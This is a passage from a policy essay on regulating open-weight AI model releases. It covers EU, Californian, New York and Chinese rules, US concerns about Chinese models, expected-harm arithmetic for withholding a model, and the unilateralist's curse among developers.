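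The operations figure is only a rough guide to danger. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about

*6 × 40 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10²⁴*

That is just under the line, however good the model is at virology. The European Commission can still designate such a model individually.

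The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Those who sign it must say in advance how much systemic risk they would accept, and proceed only if the model stays within that limit, but each developer proposes its own limit. The code also lifts the duty to guard a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, so a rival's open release can free a developer from that duty.

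California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also report on its assessments of catastrophic risk. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so the law covers open releases. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban and resembles California's.

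China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, is guidance rather than law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The new version says people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no one can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them. A Chinese legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) says regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies. The framework puts the main responsibility on companies, and 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a combination of self-assessment, outside verification and official spot checks.

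| Rule | Binding? | Main duty of a leading open-weight developer | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Assess and reduce systemic risk | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No, but the state can seek fines |
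| China's Framework 3.0 | No | Build safety into every stage of development | Not by itself, though Beijing has other powers |

The Commission's power to recall a model works for a hosted service, but it comes too late for open weights that people have already downloaded. The EU can therefore enforce a limit on open weights only by acting before publication.

The Chinese government hasn't settled its approach to open weights. Webster says it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it wanted, and infers that it found the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its position, because it already monitors the internet closely, but he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see officials moving towards a system in which companies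 publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

### Washington and Chinese models

The American debate is largely about dependence on China. In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

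American companies already use Chinese models heavily. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

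The chairs make 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, systematic testing of those models, and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times had already called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American businesses and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

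The ban might protect federal agencies from hidden flaws, but it wouldn't stop attackers, as Amodei says of a wider ban. An American model with the same abilities would be just as useful to them. The chairs therefore want Americans to depend on American open weights, and aren't arguing against open weights in general.

Their report does take misuse seriously when it discusses hacking. It says that removing the safeguards from Z.AI's latest model costs a few thousand dollars, and that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The second claim is only partly right, since Anthropic's analysis of that model implied a gap of about five months, while Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months.

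Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints. That favours rules on steps before publication, such as the sale of advanced chips, over rules on files that anyone can already copy.

### If a rival will publish anyway

Developers under pressure to withhold a model often reply that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous one, so withholding theirs would lose the benefits of release without preventing any harm. The strength of this argument depends on how soon the competitor will release its model and how certain that release is.

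Righetti's estimate of about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, from AI that helps many more people make a virus, can serve as an illustration. Suppose publication of a model causes all of those deaths, and that better defences end the danger three years from now. Publishing today then costs 36,000 expected deaths. If the developer refuses and a rival publishes after six months, the danger lasts two and a half years and costs 30,000. If *p* is the chance that the rival does publish, refusing saves

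*36,000 − 30,000 × p*

| Chance that a rival publishes after six months | Expected deaths avoided by refusing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 9,000 |
| 50% | 21,000 |
| 0% | 36,000 |

So even when a rival is certain to publish, a six-month delay saves an expected 6,000 lives. Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which makes the delay worth $6 billion to $60 billion. The world economy produces roughly $60 trillion in six months, so publishing now would have to raise output by about 0.01% to 0.1% over that period to offset the loss of those lives. With Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, both the lives saved and the required gain would be about eight times as large.

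The benefits of delay depend on defences being ready by a fixed date, regardless of when the model is released. If governments start work on DNA screening only after someone publishes a dangerous model, delaying release postpones the three dangerous years without shortening them. A developer that withholds a model should therefore tell governments why, so that they can start preparing.

The argument is stronger for some developers than for others. In April 2026 testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. An American company that published its best model would give it to attackers about seven months, on average, before a Chinese rival could. But if a company's rival will publish an equal model in two weeks, refusing to publish prevents only about 460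 expected deaths. A developer that makes this argument should name the rival model and explain why it expects that model so soon.

Publishing a leading model's weights gives competitors something to study and build on, which may bring the next dangerous release closer. Keeping the weights private and hosting the model doesn't fully prevent this, since the House chairs say federal investigations found Chinese companies using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. But a developer that refuses to release its weights can make it easier for rivals to refuse too. Companies also sometimes slow down even when they fear that others will race ahead. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some of its training to meet safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

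If the rival really will publish an equally dangerous model at once, the argument holds, because the developer's own release adds little risk. But that release also adds little benefit.

### When one developer can decide for everyone

Suppose a model would do more harm than good if published, and five developers each have one like it. Each assesses the risk honestly, but has a 10% chance of concluding by mistake that release would be beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

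*1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%*

With ten developers the chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

If the five developers voted and followed the majority, at least three of them would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 0.9%. Requiring unanimity would instead risk blocking beneficial releases. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing such a release, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it.

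Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. This makes a lone mistaken release less likely, but it also makes a vote less useful. If four companies withhold similar models, the fifth should ask what they know that it doesn't. But some of the four may be withholding theirs to sell access, and a refusal made for profit is little evidence of danger. Independent testers can help by publishing their results, since a developer can learn more from those than from counting its competitors' refusals.

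### Prospects for shared limits

Leading companies say they want others to accept similar rules. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its precautions protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company would measure in the same way. Companies could adopt stricter limits, and outsiders could compare companies immediately, even before any government enforced the minimum.

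Chinese and Western positions overlap more than the political dispute suggests. DeepSeek's policy lists nearly the same four dangers as the EU's code of practice. Framework 3.0 calls for research into shared principles for managing catastrophic AI risks. Amodei, who wants to restrict China's access to chips, also thinks the United States and China could cooperate against biological weapons. A narrow agreement on biology looks most achievable, because an engineered virus would threaten both countries and few legitimate users need a public model that can design one.

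The United States and China will find it harder to agree on limits for hacking capabilities, because both want those capabilities for themselves. Restrictions designed to keep an advantage may also differ from those designed for safety. China's proposed export controls, for example, might cover a very large but harmless model and miss a small one that contains detailed knowledge of pathogens.

Compliance is easier to check for models that companies intend to publish than for many weapons. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 through its hosted service shortly before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power over the release. An agreement could require developers to submit a model to testers from several countries, including some that train no leading models of their own, and to wait for the results. This wouldn't work for a model that a state trains in secret, but such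 a model doesn't endanger the public in the same way unless someone leaks or publishes it.

An agreement can be useful even if some developers stay out. If four of the five developers in the earlier example accepted a majority decision among themselves and one stayed out, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to about 10%. An agreement would also be easier to negotiate while few companies can train such models. As training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to release one, and any of them could cause the harm that the others held back to prevent.
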